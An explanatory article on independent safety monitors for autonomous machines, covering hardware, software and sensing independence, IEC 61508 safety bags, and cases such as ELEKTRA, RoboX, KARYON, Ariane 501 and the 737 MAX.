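# Independent safety monitors for autonomous systems

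## What a safety monitor is and why autonomous systems have one

A safety monitor is a component that watches an autonomous system and intervenes before a dangerous situation becomes an accident. The monitored system may be a warehouse robot, a driverless train, a car, an aircraft or a software agent, and it has its own software for planning routes, recognising objects and choosing actions. The monitor is responsible only for safety and is usually far smaller than that software. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, describes a mechanism that observes the system's state and intervenes according to a set of safety rules. An intervention may block a command, apply the brakes or switch to another controller.

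Masson begins with two accidents involving Knightscope security robots. In 2016, one failed to detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground at a Silicon Valley shopping centre and drove into him, causing a minor injury. A year later, a robot of the same model fell down a flight of stairs in Washington and landed in a fountain.

The first case shows how engineers distinguish a fault, a hazard and an accident. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard definition of a fault as "the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Here the fault was somewhere in the robot's detection of people. A hazard is a state that leads directly to an accident unless something changes, in this case the robot rolling towards a child on the ground. The accident is the collision. A safety monitor acts on the hazard without correcting the fault, so its designers have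 to foresee the hazard but not every fault that could cause it.

### Why fault-free software is out of reach

Masson sorts the defences against faults into four groups: preventing faults by careful design, removing them by testing and proof, forecasting their consequences, and tolerating the ones that remain. Monitors belong to the last group, and the argument for using them is that the other three defences leave some faults in place.

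Testing and verification cannot rule out every failure in planning software. The software is non-deterministic, mostly because many processes run at once, so repeating a test can give a different result. Tests on real robots are expensive, sometimes dangerous, and cover few situations. Simulation covers more, but its results hold only as far as the simulated world behaves like the real one. Model checking searches every state of a mathematical model, but the number of states grows very quickly as the system grows, and no model contains the whole environment. Fisher and colleagues, whose work Masson reviews, checked every decision that an autonomous system's decision mechanism could make. They could rule out that the system would ever intentionally move towards an unsafe situation, but an unexpected change in the surroundings could still put it in one.

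*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists four difficulties specific to components that learn from data. Nobody writes a specification for a neural network that learns from examples, so the limits of its competence stay vague. Engineers can hardly trace how it reaches an answer. Its input varies so much that testing cannot cover all the conditions in which it will operate. It can also be wrong with high confidence, which makes its confidence score a poor warning of errors. Yet a car that must find pedestrians in camera images has no alternative to such a network.

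AI components fall far short of the strictest safety standards. For the most critical systems, the standards allow about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or one in roughly 114,000 years, according to Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*. An AI component that is right 99% of the time is considered excellent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is measured per hour and the other per answer, and most wrong answers harm nobody. However, adjusting for these differences is unlikely to close the gap.

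Engineers could instead try to prove the software correct. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. The 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, needed around 165,000 lines of proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how AI has changed this. Language models now write proofs quickly, and nobody has to trust the models because a conventional proof checker rejects any wrong proof. But the checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, and a better model does not make a system's state space smaller. Formal verification is also still limited in scope. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorization systems as its present reach. For autonomous systems, the specification seems to be the harder problem. Proving a pedestrian detector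 correct would require a formal statement of what a person looks like to a camera, and engineers use a neural network precisely because nobody can write that statement.

Small components with clear rules can sometimes be proved correct. Masson cites an obstacle-avoidance algorithm that Täubig and colleagues proved correct for static obstacles, and that was later certified at the second-highest of four industrial integrity levels. Engineers therefore accept that the large system will be imperfect and apply their strictest effort to a small one. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* similarly argues that the complexity of the software makes zero faults "hardly attainable", so the system needs a separate safety channel that partially observes it and can trigger actions to keep it safe.

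A monitor also changes which component must be certified. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues explain that when a monitor checks whether an AI component's results are safe, the monitor becomes the safety function, and the AI component no longer has to meet the safety standard. However, the monitor protects only against hazards that its rules cover. Protection against any other hazard depends on the uncertified AI component.

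### One cycle of a monitor

Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a shelf down an aisle where a person is standing. Its monitor enforces a safety invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. In this case, the invariant is that the robot stays at least a set distance from people while it moves.

The monitor first reads the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser scanner measures. It doesn't need a map of the warehouse or a record of which order the shelf belongs to.

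The monitor then compares the readings with a rule. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people, with a warning distance and a shorter stop distance. The situation counts as safe beyond the warning distance, as a warning between the two distances, and as danger inside the stop distance. Too much speed or contact force can raise this level but never lower it, and an emergency signal immediately raises it to the highest level.

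The third step is the intervention. Rashid's monitor selects the mildest action that the risk level permits. The options, from mildest to strongest, are to continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop. The warehouse robot therefore slows down when it crosses the first threshold and stops when it crosses the second. Once stopped, it is in a safe state, which means it can stay there without causing harm. The cycle keeps running, and the same rule lets the robot drive on once the person has walked away.

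The monitor has to act before the robot breaks the invariant, because a moving robot takes time to stop. The safety margin is the distance between the point where the monitor acts and the point where the invariant fails. It must also allow for how far the robot can move between checks. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) presents a supervisor with four modes (Run, Warning, Brake and Safe-return) that checks a mobile robot's position at fixed intervals. Its guarantee for the time between checks assumes a limit on how fast the robot's measured position can change.

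Gorski and Nowicki (1997), in *Object-oriented Safety Monitor Synthesis*, generalized this arrangement. They surround each hazardous state with a "danger zone" of states that are still safe, and assume the system can reach the hazard only through that zone. In the warehouse this assumption mostly holds, but it fails when somebody steps out from behind a rack directly in front of the robot. A rule based on distance alone then triggers too late.

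Standing still is not always safe either. Masson cites a study by Malm and colleagues, who found that most accidents between people and robots happen when a robot crushes someone against an object. A robot that shuts down at that moment keeps the person pinned. A helicopter also cannot simply stop. Arora and colleagues gave theirs a library of emergency trajectories, computed before the flight, for its safety system to choose from.

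Rashid verified the monitor's rules with Lean, a programming language whose proofs a machine can check. The proofs establish, for instance, that the monitor never lets the robot carry on as normal at a risk level that forbids it. They don't cover the sensors or the choice of distances. If the scanner fails to detect a person in the aisle, the monitor can follow its proven rules and still let the robot drive into that person. This would be a missed hazard, a dangerous situation in which the monitor should have acted but didn't. The opposite error is a spurious intervention, such as halting the robot for a loose sheet of plastic. If the robot's planner relies on the same scanner, one dirty lens can make both the planner and the monitor fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

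### Duplicates, watchdogs, verifiers and human supervisors

Engineers have long protected critical systems by duplication. Two controllers compute the same command, and a disagreement reveals that one has failed. This works well against a broken processor or a flipped bit in memory, but badly against a design mistake, because identical copies make the same mistake and their outputs still match. Bansal and colleagues give this weakness as the reason for pairing different components instead. Planners that use different algorithms share fewer mistakes, but each still has to solve the whole task. A safety monitor has an easier task. For example, it has to recognise when a robot is too close to someone, but does not have to find the robot a good route to a packing station.

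A watchdog timer is even simpler. The monitored software must reset the timer at regular intervals, and if a reset doesn't arrive, the watchdog restarts or stops the machine. The watchdog catches a program that has crashed or frozen, but it misses a planner that steers towards a person while resetting the timer on time, because it checks only that the resets arrive.

Runtime verification comes closer to a safety monitor. A tool generates a checker from a formally stated property, and the checker follows the events in a running system and reports whether the system has satisfied the property. Kane and colleagues, in work that Masson describes, built a passive checker of this kind for an autonomous research vehicle. It monitored the vehicle's communication buses without changing the vehicle's own code, which matters because changes to the code can upset its timing and invalidate an earlier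 certificate. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) follows most researchers in distinguishing runtime enforcement, which blocks or edits unsafe actions, from runtime verification, which detects violations after the fact. The distinction can blur in practice. Gorski and Nowicki's monitor is passive and only raises an alarm, but the alarm can trigger other devices that bring the system to a safe state. Combined with that automatic response, the monitor does the job of a safety monitor, which it would not do if the alarm were only logged.

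Many driver-assistance systems rely on the driver to monitor them and take control at short notice when they can no longer handle the situation. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out that limited attention and reaction time make people unreliable in this role. Some autonomous systems also operate in remote places with no operator nearby. People can judge situations that no rule anticipates, which a safety monitor cannot do, but they are a poor choice for preventing a collision that is half a second away.

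### The names

Safety monitors have no settled name in the literature. Masson lists safety bag, safety manager, autonomous safety system, guardian agent and emergency layer as terms for one type of component, separate from the system's main control. Ferreira and colleagues, also largely from LAAS-CNRS, add safety kernel and checker and treat the whole list as names for safety monitors. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues' survey adds supervisor, safety layer, safety net and run-time checker, and a technical report on AI and functional safety in the Standards Australia catalogue has a clause on a "supervision function" that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. These components have the same purpose, but their designs differ considerably, especially in how much hardware, software and sensing they share with the system they monitor.

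### What engineers ask of a monitor

Gorski and Nowicki's list of the qualities a monitor should have is still useful. A monitor should be sensitive enough to detect every situation that would lead to a hazard, raise few false alarms, and warn early enough for the system to react. Its method and technology should differ from those of the system it watches, so that the two do not fail together. It should be simple, because simple devices are easier to make reliable, and a monitor less reliable than the system it guards would not be worth having. All this has to be technically possible at a reasonable cost.

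These demands conflict, most clearly over early warning. A larger stop distance gives the warehouse robot more time to brake, but it also makes the robot halt for people who were never in danger.

Gorski and Nowicki's example of a gas burner shows a less obvious conflict. The hazard is too much gas in the burning chamber, and they assume that no instrument can measure the concentration directly. The monitor has to infer it from events it can detect, such as commands to the gas valve and signals from a temperature sensor. Where the inference is weak, they assume the worst, so an event moves the monitor closer to an alarm even if gas isn't building up in the chamber. They accept false alarms to keep the monitor sensitive. A more detailed model of the burner might avoid some of them, but they warn that a complex monitor may introduce new threats and make the overall system less reliable.

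A monitor that intervenes too often can defeat the purpose of the machine, and one that forbids all movement makes it safe but useless. The LAAS-CNRS researchers therefore require permissiveness as well as safety, meaning that the monitor must leave the system free to do its job. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* gives the example of a mobile robot that must always be able to reach states in which it is moving. It also notes that existing monitors often have only a very crude intervention, such as an irreversible power cut. False alarms can be dangerous too, and Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues warn that too many of them can set off a cascade of errors in a system with several safety functions.

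Bansal and colleagues measured the conflict in a driving simulator. They prevented a learned driving system from detecting a parked obstacle, then compared its runs with and without a simple safety layer that detects obstacles by laser and brakes. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected system collided in all ten runs and the protected one in none. When they moved the obstacle to a neighbouring lane, where it did not block the car, the unprotected car finished all ten routes but the protected car finished only one, because the safety layer had no information about lanes and still braked for the obstacle. The experiment shows how a safety layer can brake unnecessarily, but not how often this would happen on a road, because it used only ten runs per setting, motionless obstacles and deliberately injected faults.

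As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues tested a safety layer that used the learned system's lane detection. The car finished seven routes out of ten, still without a collision, but the safety layer now depended on part of the system it was there to check. They show that their guarantee holds as long as the lane detection is correct. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the risk can be higher than with a fully separate safety layer.

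## Hardware independence, software independence and independent sensing

A monitor is useful only if it keeps working when the monitored system fails, and that depends on what the two share. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, engineers assess this by examining whether a failure of one protection function can impair another "through shared components, services, or operating conditions". In practice, then, engineers describe a monitor's independence by listing what it does not share with the monitored system.

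A monitor has hardware independence if it has its own processor, memory, power supply, clock, network connection and line to the actuators. It has software independence if it shares no developers, specification, code or tools with the monitored system, and if that system cannot alter or stall it at run time. It has independent sensing if its sensors and the software that interprets their data are separate from the monitored system's.

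Machin and colleagues divide independence slightly differently: their monitor has its own means of observation, computation and intervention. Observation corresponds to sensing, and intervention to the connection to the actuators. Computation covers both the computer and its program, which are worth separating because they fail for different reasons. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, Lundteigen's university text on the general international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, installation or use. By itself, a second computer protects only against random hardware failures.

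| Kind of independence | What the monitor does not share | A fault it protects against | A fault that can still defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processor, memory, power, clock, network, actuator line | The planner's processor dies | Both computers run the same faulty code |
| Software | Specification, developers, code, tools; write access to its memory | The planner's code contains a mistake | The shared power supply fails |
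| Sensing | Sensors and the processing of their data | The planner's camera software misses a person | The computer that runs both programs crashes |

### Separate hardware

Even if the warehouse robot's monitor runs on its own computer, a drop in voltage can reset both computers at once if they share a battery. Engineers usually address this by making loss of power safe, for example with brakes that need electricity to stay released. Similarly, one of Lundteigen's sample requirements for a chemical plant is that loss of controller power must de-energize the shutdown valves.

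A shared clock is easier to overlook. A monitor may calculate speed by counting wheel pulses per second. If the clock runs fast, each of its seconds is too short, so the monitor counts too few pulses and underestimates the robot's speed. A planner that uses the same clock calculates the same wrong speed.

Separate monitors can still fail together if they share a path to the actuators. At the Large Hadron Collider, several monitoring systems may detect a dangerous condition separately but rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* treats such channels as dependent. Two monitors on a robot with a single brake are dependent in the same way, however good each monitor is.

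Hardware independence also comes in degrees. Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, built an emergency stop with two channels on a single chip. One channel runs on a conventional processor core, and the other on a processor built from the chip's configurable logic, with a different architecture, memory organisation and timing. Each channel reads the stop button separately. A fault in one core need not affect the other, but damage to the whole chip would affect both.

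Separate hardware can still run the same software. Handermann's *"process safety architectures" system neutral solution comparison* (2016) describes industrial safety controllers that can tolerate one hardware fault. Most of them use several standard microprocessors, all running the same operating system and an identically compiled safety application. Diagnostics check that the results agree, but this cannot reveal a mistake in the application because every copy contains it.

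### Separate software

Two programs can fail together because of a shared cause, such as an error in a common specification (a common-cause failure), or because one fails and makes the other fail, perhaps by overwriting its memory (a cascading failure). *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) requires engineers to analyse both kinds before they rely on a monitor for a learned component. Using different specifications and developers reduces common-cause failures, while protection at run time reduces cascading ones.

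The protection gained by running two different programs depends on where in the development process they diverge. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020) describes a safety computer, for applications such as railways, that runs two programs generated from a single model by different code generators. Comparing the programs' behaviour during operation reveals errors that a code generator introduced, but not errors in the model, which both programs inherit.

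Separate teams can introduce differences earlier in development by writing their own programs from one specification. IEC 61508 calls this "software diversity" and acknowledges that it does not prevent errors in interpreting the specification. A safety monitor can differ from the planner even earlier, in the specification itself, because the monitor's specification concerns distances and speeds, while the planner's concerns routes and deliveries. If a case is missing from one specification, there is no particular reason to expect it to be missing from the other. However, both may rest on the same hazard analysis, and a hazard missing from that analysis will probably be missing from both specifications.

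A monitor needs run-time protection from the planner as well as its own specification. However well specified, it is useless if the planner can take all the processor time. Isolation alone is also insufficient, because two copies of one program contain the same mistakes even when they are perfectly isolated from each other.

### Separate sensing

Adding a second sensor is not enough to make a monitor's sensing independent. A robot's planner usually works with a list of objects that the robot's software has extracted from camera images or laser scans. A monitor may run its own code on its own computer and still read that list. Its hardware and software are then independent but its sensing is not, and if the list omits a person, neither the planner nor the monitor will detect that person.

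An intermediate design lets the monitor take raw data from the planner's laser scanner and process them itself. This protects it against errors in the planner's object detection, but not against a dirty lens. A monitor with its own scanner would also keep working if the planner's lens were dirty. Conversely, engineers could fit a contact bumper that the planner never uses and have a routine inside the planner's program read it. The routine would have independent sensing but share the planner's hardware and software, so a crash of the program would disable it.

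Even separate sensors are exposed to the same environment. Fog degrades two cameras at once, even if they come from different manufacturers. Replacing one camera with a different type of sensor often helps, but *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* warns against confusing diversity with independence, since one environmental disturbance can affect two technologically different barriers. Heavy rain, for instance, can degrade both a laser scanner and a camera.

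Research on safety monitors often does not address independence. Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect and the whole safety channel is free of faults, and rely on conventional redundancy and verification to ensure this. The assumption is reasonable for finding correct safety rules, but it means that a proof about the rules provides no evidence that the monitor is independent.

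### The safety bag and the diverse monitor

IEC 61508 has described safety monitors for decades. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reproduces part 7 of the 2000 edition. Section C.3.4 defines the "safety bag" as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. It protects against faults remaining in the main software's specification and implementation, and is meant only to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions".

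The definition requires a separate computer and a separate specification but does not mention sensors, so a safety bag that receives all its information from the main computer would seem to satisfy it. If the main computer is entering a potentially hazardous state, the section requires either the safety bag or the main computer to bring the system back to a safe state, but it does not specify which. Using the main computer for this would mean relying on the component that has just gone wrong.

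The 2010 edition uses the term "diverse monitor" and distinguishes a monitor in the same computer as the monitored function from one in a separate computer. The monitor and the function can therefore now share a computer, provided that the engineers can show they are independent. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2025) recommends sharing a computer where a second one is impractical, and describes separate computers as physically more independent.

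How far engineers should trust each version depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 defines four levels, with SIL 4 the strictest. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes a level as a target probability of dangerous failure for one safety function. It also warns that if the software's failure rate can't be derived with confidence, proving that the software meets its SIL may be impossible. Engineers therefore rely heavily on prescribed techniques.

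Houtermans recommends the single-computer monitor for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors, describes it as valuable at every level, particularly SIL 3 and SIL 4. The guide also places it in the middle of the standard's three-step scale of rigour. At the middle step, objective acceptance criteria can give high confidence in the result, while the top step requires systematic reasoning such as a formal proof. The lowest step is enough for SIL 1 and SIL 2, SIL 3 calls for the middle step where it is available, and SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available. On that scale, a monitor in the same computer is rigorous enough for SIL 3, but at SIL 4 an assessor could reasonably ask for something stronger. Both sources are guidance and do not determine what an assessor must accept.

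In certification, a monitor can exempt a learned component from the safety standard only if engineers demonstrate that the two are independent. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* also requires engineers to remove the fundamental causes of joint failure, and assigns the component's original safety level to the monitor. Microchip, a chip manufacturer, describes a related rule under which two sufficiently independent elements that each meet SIL 1 can together count as SIL 2, and two at SIL 2 can count as SIL 3. Designers may use an element in this way only once, so they cannot reach the top level by stacking weak components.

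The 61508 Association's guide requires engineers to treat all the software as safety-related unless they can show adequate independence between the safety functions and the rest. If the software implements functions of different levels, all of it must meet the highest one. In a robot with a neural network, the network would then have to meet the same standard as the monitor, a requirement the monitor was meant to avoid.

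### Sharing one chip

Engineers keep two programs on one processor apart by partitioning the processor's memory and time. A memory protection unit is a circuit that checks each memory access against a table of permissions. If the planner tries to write to an address that belongs to the monitor, the circuit blocks the write and reports an error. The scheduler reserves fixed time slots for the monitor. If the planner enters an endless loop, a timer interrupts it so that the monitor can still run.

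The 61508 Association's guide extends this separation to input and output and to data structures in the operating system, so that the rest of the software can never interfere with the monitor's access to what it needs. This is harder on a processor with several cores, because programs on different cores can slow each other down by competing for the same memory bus, even when neither can touch the other's data.

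Houtermans gives the example of a pump that doses a chemical. The controller is written in C++ and the monitor in C, using different development tools. Roughly every ten milliseconds, the controller sends the monitor a requested flow rate. The monitor first checks a sequence number and a checksum to detect lost or corrupted messages. It then checks that the requested flow is below a maximum, that it has not risen too quickly, and that the pump is delivering some liquid when the controller requests it. If every check succeeds, the monitor opens a gate for one cycle. Otherwise it switches the pump off.

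The monitor also has its own timer and is the only program allowed to reset the watchdog. If the monitor stalls, the watchdog expires and the hardware turns the pump off. The memory protection unit prevents the controller from writing to the safety output. These measures give the monitor considerable software independence even though it shares hardware with the controller. A shared library or global variable can undo this independence, and Houtermans recommends code reviews that look specifically for such hidden connections.

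In the example, the monitor approves the number in the message, but the controller then sends its own copy of that number to the pump. A fault that changes the copy after the message is sent would bypass the limits undetected, because the monitor's check of the measured flow only detects a pump that delivers nothing. It would be safer for the monitor to send the approved number directly to the pump.

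No partition protects against a failure of the chip. If the chip loses power or overheats, the planner and the monitor stop together, and hardware outside the chip must bring the machine to a safe state.

### From separate cabinets to common controllers

Chemical plants and refineries traditionally have one system that controls the process and another that shuts it down when it becomes dangerous, so they have tried most of the possible layouts for the two. The 61508 Association (2023) orders these layouts by how much the two systems share.

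Older safety systems are typically air-gapped, with no connection to the control system. "Integrated" layouts keep separate controllers but share some things, including engineering tools. "Common" layouts put control and safety functions in the same controller but keep separate inputs and outputs. Depending on the product, they may also have separate and different processors and separate safety communications. The most closely integrated arrangement allows control and safety input and output modules on the same network and in the same rack.

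Integrated systems were becoming more widespread in 2023, but there were still few common controllers. The association says that all these layouts have third-party certification to the second edition of IEC 61508, so a buyer cannot tell from a certificate how much the control and safety functions share. Someone can establish much of the separation in an air-gapped plant by following the cables. Checking it in a common controller is much harder for an outsider, because that depends on the internal design and the manufacturer's evidence for it.

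### Independence in published classifications

Surveys of monitors for autonomous systems have tended to start from independence. *Independent Safety Systems for Autonomy*, an early review of the field, has the word in its title and compares methods for specifying a safety system's behaviour, as well as the design characteristics and monitoring capabilities of existing systems. LAAS-CNRS similarly describes the classic approach as monitoring independent of the main control chain. This usage is convenient, but it makes independence sound like a property a monitor either has or lacks.

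*SafeDSE* (2026) treats independence as a choice for the designer. Its catalogue contains patterns with a "doer", which performs the task, and a "checker", which tests the doer's output. In one pattern, both run on the same processor. In another, they are isolated from each other and both are built to a high safety level. In a third, a doer built to a low safety level works under checkers built to a high one. This arrangement most resembles a safety monitor for a neural network.

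The catalogue also lists separately what each pattern achieves. Every doer/checker pattern can detect an implausible output. Patterns with a diverse checker have a further entry, because the checker does not reproduce a systematic fault in the doer's implementation. These entries are more informative than the word "independent" because they tie a particular kind of separation to a particular fault. They are less informative about sensing, because an output can pass a plausibility check even if the data behind it are wrong.

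### Ariane 501 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two famous failures show what happens when a system has some kinds of independence and lacks another. Neither involved a safety monitor.

Ariane 501 was the first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. Each had its own computer, gyroscopes and accelerometers, and one was a backup for the other. By the definitions above, the pair had a good deal of hardware independence and independent sensing. But both units ran identical software, much of it reused from Ariane 4.

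Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than its predecessor. About 37 seconds into the flight, a software routine that served no purpose after lift-off failed to store a value related to that speed as a 16-bit number because the value was too large. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down for the same reason within a tenth of a second. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over, and the rocket broke up.

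Ariane 5's sensors worked correctly throughout, so better ones would not have helped, and a third identical inertial reference unit would also have shut down. The inquiry board traced the decision to shut a unit down after a software error to a habit of considering only random hardware failures. If a random fault had stopped one unit, switching to the other would have been right. Different software might have saved the flight, but only if its specification had covered Ariane 5's trajectory.

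The Boeing 737 MAX had a different weakness in its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

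The aircraft had a second sensor, but MCAS did not use its data and so had no independent sensing. A second computer using the same sensor as MCAS would not have helped either. A better specification might have helped on the Ethiopian aircraft, where the reading jumped to about 75 degrees, which a simple plausibility check could have rejected. The Lion Air sensor was off by about 21 degrees, an error that is much harder to recognise without a second measurement.

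Boeing had counted on the pilots to recognise and counteract a wrong activation of MCAS. However, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and disturbed the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit. The pilots therefore had to diagnose the error amid false information caused by the same sensor.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS inactive when they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right. This is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Similarly, a warehouse robot can usually stop when its two scanners disagree. But an autonomous aircraft that relies on the disputed measurement to stay in the air would need a third source or a way to fly without it.

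## Monitors on a separate computer

One of the earliest safety monitors with its own computer went into service on a railway in 1989. It was part of ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking that Alcatel Austria began developing in 1985. An interlocking controls the signals and points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) around a station, and it has to prevent every combination of settings that could make trains collide or derail. Masson's source for the term "safety bag" is a 1991 paper by Klein on ELEKTRA's monitor.

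### Two channels in a railway interlocking

*The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes an interlocking with two channels of different design. The logic channel does the ordinary work of an interlocking, and the second channel, the safety bag, checks it.

Suppose a signaller wants to bring a train into platform 2. The logic channel works out which points must move and which signals must stay red to keep other trains away, then computes the commands. Before the commands take effect, the safety bag checks them against separately written rules. One rule might forbid a green signal while the points beyond it are unlocked, and another while a train occupies any part of the route. If the commands break no rule, the signal turns green. Otherwise it stays red.

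If the logic channel sent the train to the wrong platform over a free and locked route, the safety bag would let the commands through, because this mistake delays passengers without endangering them.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype of the safety module that needed relatively few rules, roughly 100 to 200. The prototype is a production system, a program that consists of if-then rules and applies whichever ones match the current facts. This counted as artificial intelligence in 1987, although the rules came from people and not from training data. The format suits a monitor because an engineer can check a rule about locked points without following the rest of the program. It also makes the monitor unlikely to share some of the logic channel's mistakes. For example, a programmer of the logic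 channel may put two steps in the wrong order, but a rule that describes a forbidden state has no steps to put in order.

The two channels can still fail together if the signalling regulations don't cover a dangerous case, or if both rely on the same track detectors and a detector misses a train.

When two channels must agree, a breakdown of either one can stop the trains. Kantz and Koza describe triplication as the remedy. Three computers do the same work at the same time, so the system can continue when one fails, and the failed computer can rejoin while the others keep running. If each computer were out of action for one hour in a thousand, independently of the others, at least two of the three would be down together for about three hours in a million. ELEKTRA therefore uses replicated computers to keep the railway running after a hardware fault, and two different designs to protect it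 against software mistakes.

About 15 ELEKTRA interlockings were in operation by 1995. Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, a product page from a later owner of the technology, lists ELEKTRA as an interlocking with two different software channels and approval at SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level. This long service suggests that spurious interventions are rare, since railways would be unlikely to keep buying an interlocking that often refused harmless routes. It is weaker evidence that the safety bag has prevented accidents. Establishing that would require knowing how many commands the safety bag rejected and how many of those were dangerous, and a well-tested logic channel may have issued very few commands that needed rejecting.

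ELEKTRA's conditions were also unusually favourable for a monitor. A station has a fixed layout and a limited number of routes, and a stopped train is normally in a safe state.

### A microcontroller on a tour-guide robot

The RoboX robots at the Swiss national exhibition in 2002 worked in much less orderly surroundings. Up to eleven of them drove among the visitors at once, on about 320 square metres of floor. Each was 1.65 metres tall, weighed 115 kilograms and could reach 0.6 metres per second.

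*Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*, by Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues, describes three processors in each robot. An industrial PC running Windows 2000 handled speech, the face and the buttons visitors pressed. A PowerPC processor with a real-time operating system ran the navigation software. The third processor was a PIC, a small microcontroller used only for safety. Its clock ran at 20 megahertz, compared with 400 megahertz for the navigation processor.

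The first layer of protection was the "security controller", a program on the navigation processor. It had software watchdogs for speed control, obstacle avoidance, the laser driver and the bumper driver. If one of these tasks failed, the security controller either restarted it or stopped the robot, switched on a warning light and e-mailed the maintenance staff. This works when a single task crashes but not when the whole processor or its operating system fails, so the robot also had the PIC.

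The PIC made three checks:

- The security controller had to send a regular signal, which showed that it and the operating system were still running.
- The security controller had to acknowledge every bumper contact.
- The robot had to stay below its maximum speed.

If any check failed, the PIC short-circuited the motor windings and sounded an alarm. A turning motor generates a voltage, and in a short-circuited motor this voltage drives a current that brakes the wheels. The PIC could therefore stop the robot without the navigation processor.

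Two of the three checks relied on signals from the processor that the PIC was monitoring. The PIC treated a missing signal as a failure, so the robot would stop if the processor crashed. However, these checks could not detect a processor that sent every signal on time while steering the robot into a display case.

Something similar happened in the fifth week, when the exhibition hall became very hot and laser scanners failed. The obstacle-avoidance software kept receiving the last available scan, and the robot collided with the next object in its path. The navigation processor was presumably still running and the robot was within its speed limit, so nothing triggered the PIC before the impact.

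The engineers then added a check for this failure to the security controller, which ran on the navigation processor rather than on the PIC, whose three checks did not involve the scans. A program that receives the scans can detect a frozen one fairly easily. Real measurements always contain a little noise, so a long run of identical scans almost certainly means that the scanner has stopped.

Over 159 days, the robots ran for 13,313 hours, travelled 3,316 kilometres and served more than 680,000 visitors. Tomatis and colleagues counted 4,086 critical failures, which stopped a robot until someone helped it. The interaction PC caused 3,216 of them, the navigation processor 694 and other hardware 176. In 504 of the 694 navigation failures, the robot had lost track of its position, mainly because somebody had moved it by hand without disconnecting the motors. The other 190 were software errors,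 about one every 70 hours.

The PC thus failed about 17 times as often as the navigation software, which supports the decision to keep everything related to movement off the PC. The figures group failures by the component that failed rather than by the mechanism that stopped the robot, so they don't show how often the PIC intervened or whether it ever prevented an injury.

The low speed probably also contributed a good deal to safety. At 0.6 metres per second, a robot of this weight has a kinetic energy of about 21 joules, roughly that of a two-kilogram bag dropped from one metre when it lands. The average speed while moving was a sixth of the maximum. The speed check is therefore the most valuable of the three, in the sense that it limits the harm from collisions that the other two don't prevent.

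### A safety kernel that lowers the level of service

The PIC's only intervention was to stop. On a motorway, an abrupt stop can itself cause an accident. The European research project KARYON, which worked on cooperating vehicles, therefore designed a monitor called a "safety kernel" that leaves a function running but limits what it may do.

*Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, by Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, explains this with levels of service. A car may detect obstacles with a camera and software that identifies the type of obstacle, or with a simple distance sensor. The camera gives a higher level of service but doesn't always work well, for example in poor light. In another example, the higher level lets a car keep a shorter distance from the vehicle ahead, but it is permitted only while the sensor data have a validity score above 70. When the score falls to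 70 or below, the kernel selects the lower level and the car has to keep a longer distance.

This arrangement needs a lowest level that is always available, so the engineers have to verify in advance that the components for this level will work reliably and on time. A distance sensor that supports this level therefore has to meet much stricter requirements than the camera, even though the camera provides more information.

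KARYON's prototype kernel ran on its own board. The main chip was an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The team configured it as a complete processor, using a design common in the European space industry. The kernel's hardware was therefore more independent than that of most monitors, but it had no sensors. It depended on the monitored components to send regular signals showing they were running, along with validity scores for their data.

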